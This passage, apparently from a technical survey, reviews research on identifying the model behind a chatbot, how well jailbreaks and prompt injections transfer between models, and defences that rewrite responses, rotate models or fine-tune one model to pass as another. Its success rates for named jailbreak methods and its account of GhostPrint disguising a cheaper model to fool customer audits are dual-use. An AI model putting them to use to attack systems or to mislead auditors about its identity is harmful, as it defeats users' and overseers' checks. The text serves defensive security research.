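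Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 90% of the time when computed on the target's weights, but only 35% of the time when computed on one retrained copy, even though the copy had the same design and similar training data. When the attacker trained many copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of attacks computed on the target itself.

In a further test, the target read different parts of each file than the public version did, and the attacker didn't know which parts. The attacker first sent test files to narrow down which parts the target read, then trained new copies that read the likely ones. This took fewer copies than guessing the parts at random, so identifying part of the system did reduce the work the attack required. Google later adopted a defence that scrambles each file with a secret key before the network processes it. Against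 this defence, even an attacker with 512 copies trained with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An operator who deploys a public language model unchanged has no comparable secret in the weights.

### Knowing whether the target is defended

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much it helps an attacker to know whether a target has been trained to resist attacks. The researchers tried nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, building each attack on either a defended or an undefended model.

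Attacks worked better when the model they were built on matched the target in whether it was defended. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, attacks built on undefended models made undefended targets mislabel 77% of images on average, while attacks built on defended models made them mislabel at most 28%. Against defended targets, attacks built on defended models caused error rates of 19 to 21%, compared with 15% for attacks built on undefended models.

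But telling the attacker whether the target was defended made little difference once both sides chose sensibly. The figures below are for one attack on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

| Attack built on | Errors by an undefended target | Errors by a defended target |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender must announce whether the model is defended, its best choice is to defend it. The attacker then builds the attack on a defended model, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender does slightly better by randomly leaving the model undefended about 22% of the time. The attacker can no longer be sure of a match, and the error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, secrecy lowered the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 cases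 and made no difference in the other seven.

Identifying the model helps an attacker little because undefended models are so much easier to attack that the defender can rarely risk using one. The attacker can assume that the target is defended and will usually be right. Similarly, an operator who switches between language models so that attackers target the wrong one can rarely risk using a model that is much weaker than the others.

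### Matched and mismatched attacks on language models

Pasquini and colleagues identified the language model behind a chatbot and then attacked it, a combination that is rare. Their single success does not show how much identification helped, since an attack that works only 20% of the time could also have produced it. They did not try an untailored attack, or one built for a different model, on the same chatbot. For that comparison, they refer readers to the earlier paper that introduced the attack method.

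Other studies measure how well attacks transfer between models, without the identification step. Among leading models, the widest gap between success on the same model and success on others comes from a public competition in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks from the competition succeeded at least half the time when rerun on the same model, for both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on most other models, but only 1 to 5% of the time on Claude Opus. A gap of 40 points or more would make identification very valuable to an attacker with only one attempt.

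How much identifying the model helps depends heavily on how the attacker builds the attack. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) compared an attack that uses one model's gradients with an attack designed to transfer. When moved to Llama 3.1, the first fell from 58.6% success to 5.55%, and the second fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. If the target were equally likely to be any of three models, and each attack succeeded at its higher rate on the model it was built for and at its lower rate on the other two, identifying the target with certainty would add 35 percentage points to the first attack's success rate and 18 to the second's. Without knowing the model, an attacker using the second would succeed 53% of the time, nearly as often as an attacker who knew the model and used the first.

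Drops of this kind can overstate the benefit of matching, since the second model may be harder to attack. The opposite can also happen, as in results from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025). The first three attacks below searched for prompts that work on Llama 3, while the fourth, Inpainting, is not tailored to any target. The last column covers three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist attacks.

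| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi 4 Mini | Hardened versions of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70% | 72% | 29% | 0–7% |
| AutoDAN | 59% | 97% | 0% | 0–2% |
| PAIR | 25% | 66% | 41% | 0–12% |
| Inpainting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88–100% |

All three tailored attacks did better on Qwen than on the model they were built for, so Qwen's weakness mattered more than the mismatch. Attacks built on the ordinary Llama 3 almost always failed on its hardened versions, so an attacker who recognised Llama 3 but missed the extra training would gain little. Inpainting worked on nearly every model, so an attacker who had it would have almost no reason to identify the model.

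Some attacks work only on the model used to create them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found this for soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of words. Soft prompts are of little use against a deployed application, however, because its users can only type text.

Tailoring can also add very little. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) trained a language model to write jailbreaks, then gave it limited extra training against Llama2-7B-Chat. The extra training raised its success on that model by 3.8% and also raised it on two other models, but lowered it by 4.3% on Llama3-8B. The jailbreak writer had already learned most of what worked on Llama 2, at least compared with what this short extra training could add.

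Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. In the competition, attacks found on robust models worked on many others, while attacks found on vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar asymmetry among open-weight models, where attacks from the smaller models transferred poorly to the largest, which has 120 billion parameters. An attacker who is unsure of the model may therefore do better building the attack on the most robust candidate than on the most likely one. In the three-candidate example, an attack that worked 60% of the time on every model would be the best choice until the attacker was more than two-thirds sure of one candidate.

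The best attack can differ between models, but an attack chosen for one model can work almost as well on another. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models. When two models came from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training), the best template was the same in 67% of pairs. When they came from separate runs on the same data, it was the same in 27%. But the prompts that worked best on one model were about 7% less effective on a model from another run, and about 8% less effective if the training data also differed. The models were all small, with one billion parameters, and shared the same architecture and safety training, so the loss between models from different companies could be much larger.

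None of these studies measures how an attack's success changes as the attacker's belief about the model improves. The closest experiment is in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker learns which attack works on the target without trying to identify the model. A program chose among 70 known jailbreaks and gradually favoured the ones that worked. After training on about 9,000 harmful requests, it was tested on 1,239 new ones. Across 15 open-weight models, the best version of the program succeeded 37 percentage points more often than choosing jailbreaks at random, and longer training generally led to higher success.

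The benefit of choosing well varied between targets. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a jailbreak that was among the best on other models succeeded 6% of the time, while the program achieved 49%. An attacker who recognised gpt-oss-20b and had practised on a copy could have avoided the unsuitable jailbreak from the start. But choosing the right attack first again mattered less when several attempts were allowed. When the program could try five jailbreaks on each request, its success rate averaged as much as 97% across all the models. However, 44% of the requests succeeded with no jailbreak, so these results probably overstate how well attacks would transfer to a well-protected service.

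Shukla and colleagues also had the program practise on one model and attack another, as an attacker would after fingerprinting. Practising on Google's Gemma 3 12B gave 87% success on Gemma 3 27B, only two percentage points less than practising on the 27B model itself. Practising on the 4B version gave 82%. In a small trial on Grok, a proprietary model, the program succeeded 21% of the time after practising on Llama 3.1 8B.

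The Gemma result matters because fingerprinting tools most often confuse closely related models. Suppose a tool names the right model 80% of the time, and attacks succeed 50% of the time when matched to the model and 10% when mismatched. Overall, 42% of attacks then succeed. If the tool only ever confuses the model with close relatives, on which the attack works 45% of the time, the overall rate rises to 49%, almost the 50% that perfect identification would give. The hardened versions of Llama 3 are the exception, because an attacker who mistook one of them for the original would usually fail.

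## Experiments on altering responses

The easiest way to alter responses is to replace only the most revealing ones. Pasquini and colleagues tested this against LLMmap, with a defender who knows what kinds of questions the attacker asks.

### Replacing the most revealing answers

The defence checks the model's output, because an attacker can reword questions to get around a list of forbidden ones. It flags any response that contains all or part of a model or vendor name, or a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot provide". LLMmap's two most effective kinds of probe elicit these responses by asking about the model's identity or requesting something it should refuse. The application replaces a flagged response with either a fixed sentence ("I cannot answer that") or the answer of another model, drawn at random from LLMmap's 42.

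The fixed sentence and the borrowed answers each cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The borrowed answers cut it further because they supply false evidence, which misleads a classifier trained on unaltered responses, while a fixed sentence only removes evidence.

Pasquini and colleagues then let the attacker replace both kinds of probe with others that the filter did not cover, and accuracy returned to about its undefended level. An operator could extend the filter to more kinds of answer, but the attacker could then switch to everyday prompts, which no filter can block without also blocking customers. The recovery in accuracy is the main experimental support for their view that full concealment is impractical.

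The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a filter for two kinds of answer fails once the attacker asks about something else. It did not test a defence that alters every response or measure how often the filter would spoil an honest user's answer. For example, a shopping assistant that recommended a Google phone would trigger the vendor rule.

Borrowed answers also carry a safety risk, because the randomly chosen replacement may comply with a dangerous request that the original model refused. The fixed sentence avoids this risk but still reveals that the model was about to refuse or name itself. Models differ in what they refuse, so an attacker who recognised the sentence could record which questions produce it to help identify the model.

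Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, used a similar defence to stop attackers from copying image classifiers. Attackers usually lack pictures like those the classifier was trained on, so they send unfamiliar ones, on which the classifier is less confident. The defence answers those with labels from a second network trained to be wrong. On a set of flower photographs, the attacker's copy reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under a rival defence that altered every response slightly. Honest users got about the same accuracy under both defences. Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute part of the difference between the copies to the fact that slightly altered responses remain correlated with the originals and so still leak information. But their defence depends on the attacker's queries looking unusual, and a fingerprinting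 attacker can send ordinary ones.

### Rewriting every answer

Kurian and colleagues skipped the detection step and had a second language model, the filter, reword every response. For each run of LLMmap, they picked a filter at random from the nine small models in their attack experiments, excluding the model being disguised. They wrote seven versions of the filter's instructions and tested each one 20 times on every model.

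Without a filter, LLMmap identified the right model in 178 of 180 runs. With one, it was right between 24.4% and 47.4% of the time, depending on the filter's instructions. The most effective instructions told the filter that it was taking part in a security exercise and should subtly disguise the response. Accuracy also varied by model, falling from 90–100% without a filter to 5–45% with one. The filter seems to have been less effective against the three probes that Kurian and colleagues had found by reinforcement learning, causing 5 to 15 errors per model, apparently in 20 attempts each.

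To check that the rewritten responses kept their meaning, the team measured the cosine similarity between each response's embeddings before and after rewriting, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. With the most effective instructions, the similarity averaged 0.956.

That score shows that the two texts are about the same thing, but it can miss changes to the facts. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams, or deleting the word "not", may barely change the vector. One of the seven versions instructed the filter to replace the details it removed with "plausible, misleading alternatives", yet its average similarity was 0.968, the joint highest. The team ranked the instructions by weighting similarity and the rate of failed identification equally, but similarity only ranged from 0.944 to 0.968, so the ranking depended almost entirely on identification. Kurian and colleagues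 acknowledge that the filter loses the exact wording, which would matter for code, quotations or legal text.

The filter also leaves traces of its own style. With the most effective instructions, LLMmap named the filter model in 17.2% of its verdicts, the original model in 24.4%, and neither in about 58%. Because the filter changed from run to run, the 17.2% was spread over many names, while the 24.4% all went to the true model. An attacker who repeated the test could therefore look for the most frequent name. Kurian and colleagues warn that such a pattern may emerge. Counting verdicts would probably fail for a model that LLMmap named only 5% of the time, unless the wrong verdicts were spread over very many names.

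The largest of the nine models has 10.7 billion parameters, so the filters were about as capable as the models they edited. An operator of a leading model would need an equally capable filter or risk making the model's answers worse. A more serious limitation is that LLMmap's classifier was not trained on rewritten text. An adaptive attacker would run the candidate models' responses through a similar filter and train the classifier on the results.

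### Attackers who train on rewritten text

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, ran this kind of test on passages about financial risk instead of chat responses. Seven models each wrote 16,384 of them, and other models rewrote them in four ways. The table shows how often a classifier based on short character sequences identified the source correctly. Random guessing would be correct 14% of the time.

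| Rewriting | Trained on original text only | Trained on all four kinds of rewriting | Trained on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Imitating the style of company filings | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewriting to evade identification | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Rewriting therefore lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained only on original text, but it left enough evidence for one trained on rewritten text to identify the model. Two other classifiers trained on original text did even worse on the imitated company filings. A word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 29.0%, and a neural network's fell from 96.0% to 9.4%, which is below chance. The 29.0% is close to the 24.4% that Kurian and colleagues reported, so much of their filter's success may also come from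 using a classifier that wasn't trained on rewritten text.

The last column suggests that the attacker does not need to know exactly how the operator rewrites responses. Armstrong cautions that all four methods are forms of rewording, so the results may not extend to other kinds of alteration. The classifier also had thousands of passages per model on a single subject, which makes the task easier than identifying a chatbot from a few varied answers.

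In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite ordinary chat responses from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Classifiers trained on the rewritten text identified the original model from a single response 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, compared with 97.8% for unaltered responses. Summarising each response in one paragraph lowered accuracy to 58.1%, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

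Other tests by the same team help explain why altered responses remain so identifiable. Accuracy was still 88.9% when all the words in a response were shuffled, so vocabulary alone is very informative. It was 73.1% when everything except formatting marks, such as headings and bullet points, was blanked out. Removing one kind of clue does little to conceal the model, because the others remain. When the researchers told four small open-weight models to write in plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting answers to 100 words left it at 93.0%. Paraphrasing changes the words but mostly keeps the original model's choice of what to mention and how much detail to give.

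Summarising removes more identifying information because it discards content, which also makes the responses less useful to users. It only delays an attacker who can ask several questions. If the classifier is right 58.1% of the time and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other four models, each summarised response adds about 0.8 nats of evidence for the true model over any one rival. The attacker would reach odds of 19 to 1 over that rival after about four responses.

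### Fine-tuning a model to pass as another

Training can remove differences between models' responses that remain after rewriting. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier trained on the two models' responses then told them apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Training can also create differences. When the team fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Much of a model's recognisable style therefore seems to come from the text used in fine-tuning.

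Fingerprint spoofing alters one model's responses to look like those of a specific other model. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) developed GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weak model to pass as a stronger one. They considered a provider that charges for the strong model and a customer who audits the service with a fingerprinting tool.

The theory behind GhostPrint concerns a single step inside a model, which multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix. Let W be the strong model's matrix, W′ the weak model's, and R = W − W′ the difference between them. GhostPrint uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, which leaves W′ unchanged and adds a correction AB. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. AB has rank at most r, a small number that the provider chooses. The remaining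 error on input x is the length of Rx − ABx.

The first result says that the weak model can't imitate the strong one on every input. If W has rank k₁ and W′ has the lower rank k₂, then R has rank at least k₁ − k₂. When r is smaller than that, no correction can cancel R completely. Some input of length 1 must then produce an error of at least σ, the smallest non-zero singular value of R. (The singular values measure how much R stretches inputs along its separate directions.)

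The second result applies when the auditor's questions are all rather alike. Suppose that their internal representations average zero and have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along their main directions. With the best correction,

average squared error ≤ ‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R. If the questions vary in only r directions, the bound is zero.

The third result concerns weak classifiers, where the auditor's classifier receives the output only through a matrix C. After the provider's best correction, the largest error visible to the classifier is the (r + 1)th singular value of CᵀR. This is zero when C has rank r or less, because the provider can then correct everything the classifier uses.

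For example, suppose R has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and the correction has rank 1. The correction that minimizes the worst-case error removes the direction with singular value 4 and leaves an error of up to 2. But if the auditor's questions have variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, a different correction reduces the average squared error to at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32, compared with up to 16.05 without any correction.

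These results explain why spoofing might work but do not prove that it does. A real model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, and an error in one layer may or may not change the text. The unavoidable error σ could also be tiny. GhostPrint used corrections of rank 16, while LLMmap's classifier reads embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so the condition for zero visible error probably does not hold exactly. The first result also does not cover a strong model posing as a weaker one, which an operator who only wants to mislead attackers might prefer.

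GhostPrint collects the strong model's answers to the kinds of question an auditor would ask, then trains the weak model to reproduce those answers and, where available, the strong model's token probabilities. An optional further stage uses a substitute for the auditor's classifier. The weak model generates eight answers to each question, the substitute picks the one that looks most like the strong model's, and the weak model trains on that answer. The provider needs to know what kind of questions and classifier the auditor uses, but not the exact questions.

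Zhang and colleagues tested GhostPrint against three auditing methods: LLMmap, model equality testing, and a classifier like the one Sun and colleagues built, trained to tell the weak model from the strong one. Model equality testing is a statistical test that compares a sample of responses with a reference sample from the claimed model. The table shows how often the service passed as the strong model under each method.

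| Weak model and claimed model | Auditor | Weak model undisguised | Plain rewriting | GhostPrint | Real strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | LLMmap | 12% | 20% | 95% | 92% |
| | Two-model classifier | 7% | 1% | 59% | 99% |
| | Equality test | 7% | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | LLMmap | 4% | 40% | 76% | 81% |
| | Two-model classifier | 7% | 34% | 71% | 99% |
| | Equality test | 33% | 33% | 40% | 97% |
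| Phi-3 mini as medium | LLMmap | 6% | 0% | 80% | 91% |
| | Two-model classifier | 29% | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| | Equality test | 43% | 33% | 60% | 97% |

GhostPrint did far better than plain rewriting against LLMmap, but the table makes it look better than it is in some ways. Zhang and colleagues trained six versions for each pair of models and reported the best one separately for each auditor, so no single version achieved all three figures for a pair. Their plain rewriting method also differed from the filter Kurian and colleagues tested, because the weak model rewrote its own answer to sound more expert, with no information about the strong model's style. The comparison therefore does not show how well a separate filter model would hide the original model.

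The audits also used few responses. LLMmap and the two-model classifier classified one response at a time. The two-model classifier accepted the disguised Gemma model 58.5% of the time and the real one 98.8% of the time, so an auditor who knew these rates could reach 19-to-1 odds that the model was fake with about three independent responses. For Phi-3, where the rates are 64% and 77%, the auditor would need about 66 responses. The equality test used only ten answers to one question, too few to reliably reject even the undisguised Phi-3 mini. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,000 responses, it rejected every disguised model, but few customers would pay for an audit of that size.

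GhostPrint also works best on the kind of questions used in its training. Versions of Gemma trained on LLMmap's probes passed LLMmap 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 19% to 28% for versions trained on ordinary chat. A provider can partly solve this by training a separate correction for each auditor and adding a small component that determines how to mix them. Models with all three corrections passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time and the two-model classifier 51% to 58% of the time. Passing LLMmap was harder when imitating a model from another family. Gemma 2B posing as Qwen2 7B never passed, and Qwen2 1.5B posing as Gemma 7B passed 6% of the time, although both passed the two-model classifier over 95% of the time.

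The disguised models remained about as capable as before and did not gain the strong models' abilities. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 0.7 points of the undisguised weak models' scores, and their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, changed by at most 2.4 points. The disguised Gemma model solved 8.7% of the mathematics problems, while the strong Gemma model solved 49.6%. An auditor who marked the answers would need about eight problems on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the model was the disguised one. For Phi-3, whose two versions are closer in ability, it would take about 150. Both estimates assume that the provider has not trained the weak model on the test problems.

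Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer resources, from *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025). It blocks the most likely tokens at the start of each response. Nasery and colleagues designed it to defeat ownership marks, such as secret question-and-answer pairs that developers train into a model to recognise stolen copies. Together with their other attacks, it completely defeated eight of ten marking schemes. When Zhang and colleagues used it to make a model pass as the strong model in the same family, it passed LLMmap only 5% to 28% of the time. Changing a few words can break a mark that depends on an exact answer, but it does less to hide a model's style, which runs through the whole response.

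### Rewriting towards a chosen model

An operator who cannot fine-tune a model, for example because another company owns it, can still rewrite its responses to resemble those of a chosen target. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ForgePrint, a method for doing this, on summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini. All four models summarised the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles, so differences between the summaries came from the models and not the subject matter.

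For each pair of models, ForgePrint first compares their summaries and writes instructions for turning one style into the other. To make GPT resemble Gemini, for instance, it adds words such as "this" and "also" and splits long sentences. It keeps only the instructions that make the text look more like the target to a classifier the attacker has trained. A 26-billion-parameter model then follows the instructions to produce several versions of each summary, and the classifier picks the best. Finally, a 4-billion-parameter model learns to produce such rewrites in one pass. Its training rewards accuracy first and resemblance to the target second.

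Yuan and colleagues judged the results with separate classifiers that ForgePrint had never queried. They identified the right model for 85.9% of unaltered summaries. After ForgePrint rewrote the summaries, they identified the chosen target 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier rewriting method. On news stories alone, the figures were 70.2% and 39.3%. The small model did better than the large model it had learned from, which reached 50.7% overall.

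Success depended much more on the model being imitated than on the model that wrote the text. ForgePrint made text pass as Claude's 39.7% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three targets. The rate for Claude ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news, so an operator would need to test a disguise on the application's subject matter.

ForgePrint's rewritten summaries scored 0.659 for factual support on AlignScore, an automated measure, about the same as the best earlier method's 0.667. ForgePrint's lead barely changed when only rewrites of similar faithfulness were compared. But no human checked the rewrites, and the summaries all came from a single prompt at temperature zero, so they were more uniform than a deployed chatbot's output.

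Success depended heavily on which models the classifiers could choose from. On news stories, it fell from 70% to 41% when the researchers added the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B to the list, and to 48% when they added Qwen3.5-9B. Many of the forgeries evidently resembled an open-weight model more than the commercial target. ForgePrint uses Gemma models, so it may leave some of its own style in the text, as the filters of Kurian and colleagues did. When the original text came from Gemma 4 and the researchers trained the small model further on that task, its output passed as the chosen commercial model's 68.3% of the time, even with Gemma on the list.

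Yuan and colleagues did not retrain the judging classifiers on forged summaries. Armstrong's results suggest that retraining would help considerably, since an attacker who knew about ForgePrint could add "GPT rewritten as Claude" as a candidate. The forgeries might be harder to recognise than ordinary paraphrases because the system that wrote them was trained to imitate one model's style, but this has not been tested.

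### Hiding and impersonating

Hiding a model leaves the attacker unsure which of several candidates it is, while impersonation convinces the attacker that it is a particular wrong one. An operator can hide a model without successfully impersonating another. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the least effective rewriting method made the classifiers name a wrong model 61.3% of the time. They named the chosen target 20.4% of the time, as expected if their errors were split evenly among the three other models. With ForgePrint, they named a wrong model 85.7% of the time and the target 60.8% of the time.

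Imitating another model can reduce an attacker's success more than hiding the model does. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, a matched attack succeeds 80% of the time and a mismatched one 20%. If A's operator hides the model perfectly, the attacker has to guess and succeeds 40% of the time. If the operator instead makes A's responses match B's exactly, an attacker who assumes they are unaltered reaches odds of 19 to 1 for B over A after about 12 responses. The attacker then uses the attack matched to B, which succeeds only 20% of the time, half the rate from guessing.

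Impersonation works best while it is rare or unknown, because an attacker who suspects it loses much less. Suppose the three models are equally common and the attacker knows that half the operators of A disguise it as B. A system whose responses look like B's then runs B with probability two-thirds and A with probability one-third. The attacker tries B first. If that fails, the probability of A rises to two-thirds, and the attacker switches. An unsuspecting attacker who starts with odds of 99 to 1 for B would need four failures before A became more likely.

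An operator who disguises a model as a very robust one might lead attackers to build attacks that also work on the real model, since attacks built on robust models tend to transfer best. Disguising it as a vulnerable model would waste more of the attackers' effort but might attract more attackers.

Rewriting meant only to hide a model can also mislead by accident. Armstrong tested a classifier that could decline to answer when several sources remained plausible. After paraphrasing, it committed to a single source for only 5.8% of passages and was wrong on 0.3% of all passages. When the rewriting imitated company filings, it committed to a single source for 54.7% of passages and was wrong on 40.8% of all passages. The error rate reached 85.7% for passages from one of the seven models. An attacker who gets no answer knows to try something else, such as an attack that works on many models, but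 a confident wrong answer gives the attacker no reason to do so.

Impersonating another model also requires more consistency than hiding the real one. The system has to match the target in every way the attacker might check, including ability, billing and response times, and a single clear mismatch can expose it. The borrowed answers in LLMmap's defence test would be too inconsistent, because each came from a randomly chosen model. Always borrowing from the same model would be more convincing on the flagged questions, but the unflagged answers would still come from the original model.

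### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Effect on identification | Cost in quality | Extra work per response | Result against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence for flagged answers (Pasquini and colleagues) | Accuracy falls by more than half | Users lose the flagged answers | A search for set phrases | Other probes restore accuracy |
| Another model's answer for flagged answers (Pasquini and colleagues) | Accuracy falls further | Replacement may be worse or unsafe | A second answer when flagged | Other probes restore accuracy |
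| Random filter model (Kurian and colleagues) | 99% falls to 24% | 0.956 similarity, facts unchecked | A full rewrite | Not tested |
| Paraphrase (Armstrong) | 98.7% falls to 53.1% | Not measured | A full rewrite | 99.8% after retraining |
| Paraphrase (Sun and colleagues) | Tested only with retraining | Not measured | A full rewrite | 91.4%, down from 97.8% |
| Summary (Sun and colleagues) | Tested only with retraining | Loses detail | A shorter rewrite | 58.1%, down from 97.8% |
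| GhostPrint (Zhang and colleagues) | LLMmap accepts the fake 76–95% of the time | Stays at the weak model's level | Almost none after training | Larger equality test rejects it |
| ForgePrint (Yuan and colleagues) | True source named 14% of the time, target 61% | Similar to other rewriting methods | One pass through a small model | Classifiers not retrained on forgeries |

Nobody has tested the defences that leave the lowest identification rates, 24% and 14%, against a retrained classifier. When Armstrong and Sun and colleagues retrained classifiers on paraphrased text, accuracy on chat models recovered to over 90%. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, it recovered only to 71.7%, compared with 87.3% on unaltered text. Summarising was more effective against retrained classifiers, but it has drawbacks that most applications could not accept. The low figures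 therefore apply mainly to attackers who run a standard tool and do not suspect a defence.

Rewriting also delays the response, because a filter that works on the whole answer can't start until the model has finished. Kurian and colleagues tried adding a third model to check the filter's work and dropped it, partly because it took much longer. They suggest that a smaller, specialised filter might be enough, and ForgePrint's 4-billion-parameter rewriter is some evidence for this.

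Altering the text does not remove other clues, such as the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry it. After a rewrite, these would reflect the filter model as well as the original. Pouryousef and colleagues list ways to obscure them, including padding packets, sending tokens in groups and adding dummy traffic. Each of these uses more bandwidth, slows the response or makes the service less convenient.

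## Experiments on switching models

In model rotation, an operator changes which model answers, over time or at random. Evidence an attacker gathered earlier may then point to a model that is no longer running, and an attack prepared for one model may reach another. If the operator only alters responses, the same model still produces every answer, so an attacker who adapts to the alteration can keep accumulating evidence. Researchers have mostly tested model rotation on image classifiers and malware detectors.

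### How switching changes the attacker's belief

Suppose that before each response, with probability r, the operator draws the answering model afresh from a pool in which model i has a share π(i). The draw may pick the same model again. An attacker who knows r and the shares first adjusts each belief for a possible switch:

b̃(i) = (1 − r) b(i) + r π(i).

The attacker then applies Bayes' rule to the next response as before, with b̃ in place of b. This is the standard calculation for a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and the observer sees only noisy signs of it.

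The adjustment pulls every belief back towards the pool's shares, so before any response, the belief that model i will produce it is at most 1 − r + r π(i), however good the earlier probes were. The table uses the earlier example with models A, B and C and the same four responses, but now with equal shares and a 30% chance of a fresh draw each time.

| Response | Belief in A, no switching | Belief that A gave this response, with switching | Belief that A will give the next one |
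|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | – | 0.33 |
| Class 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Class 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Class 2 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Class 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The last column is the relevant one for an attack, because whichever model answers next receives the attack. If matched attacks succeed 80% of the time and mismatched ones 20%, the attacker's expected success after four responses is 56%, compared with 71% without switching. Even a perfect probe, which always identified the model that had just answered, would raise the attacker's belief about the next model only to 0.8 and expected success to 68%. If the chance of a fresh draw were 1% instead of 30%, a perfect probe would raise that belief above 0.99, and switching would barely limit the attacker.

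### Switching on a schedule

An operator who changes models every week, or every thousand queries, leaves the attacker plenty of time between changes. LLMmap needs eight questions to identify a model, so an attacker who starts just after a change could use eight of the thousand queries for identification and the rest for the attack. An attacker who knows the schedule can discard old evidence at each change.

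Not knowing the schedule slows the attacker more. Suppose A has answered 50 queries and the operator then switches to B. An attacker who assumes a fixed model has about 11 nats of evidence for A over B. Each response from B reverses 0.24 nats of it, so returning to even odds takes about 46 responses. If the attacker instead allows for a 1% chance of a fresh draw before each response, the odds for A over B before any response are capped at about 300 to 1, and returning to even odds takes roughly 24 responses at most.

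### Drawing a model for every query

If the operator draws a new model for each query, r is 1 and the belief always returns to the pool's shares. Earlier responses then don't help an attacker predict which model will answer next. The attacker can still learn the shares from them, because the probability of each response class is the average of the models' probabilities for that class, weighted by how often each model answers. In the example, an attacker who counts the three classes can solve for the three shares.

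An attacker who assumes that there is only one model can identify one that isn't in the operator's pool. If the operator draws A or C with equal probability, the three classes appear with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. This is much closer to B's pattern than to A's or C's, and after about 13 responses the attacker reaches odds of 19 to 1 for B over either of them. An attack matched to B then succeeds 20% of the time, while an attacker who knows the pool uses an attack matched to A or C and succeeds 50% of the time. Distinguishing this pool from B takes about 136 responses to the original probe.

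Choosing a model at random also has a drawback when an attacker can try repeatedly. An attack that always works on model A and never on B or C would never succeed against an application that always runs B. If the operator instead picks one of the three at random for each attempt, the attack succeeds a third of the time, and an attacker who tries five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

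### Choosing the mix as a game

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) chose how often to use each network by solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to a random mix of networks, without knowing whether it faces an honest user or an attacker. The attacker is assumed to know the mix and choose the best attack against it. The solution maximises average accuracy, weighting honest and hostile images by how common the defender expects each to be.

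The first test used three networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The attacker had three attacks, one built on each network, and each attack altered the images slightly. The table shows how often each attack caused an error.

| Network answering | Attack built on convolutional | Attack built on feed-forward | Attack built on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% |
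| Feed-forward | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% |

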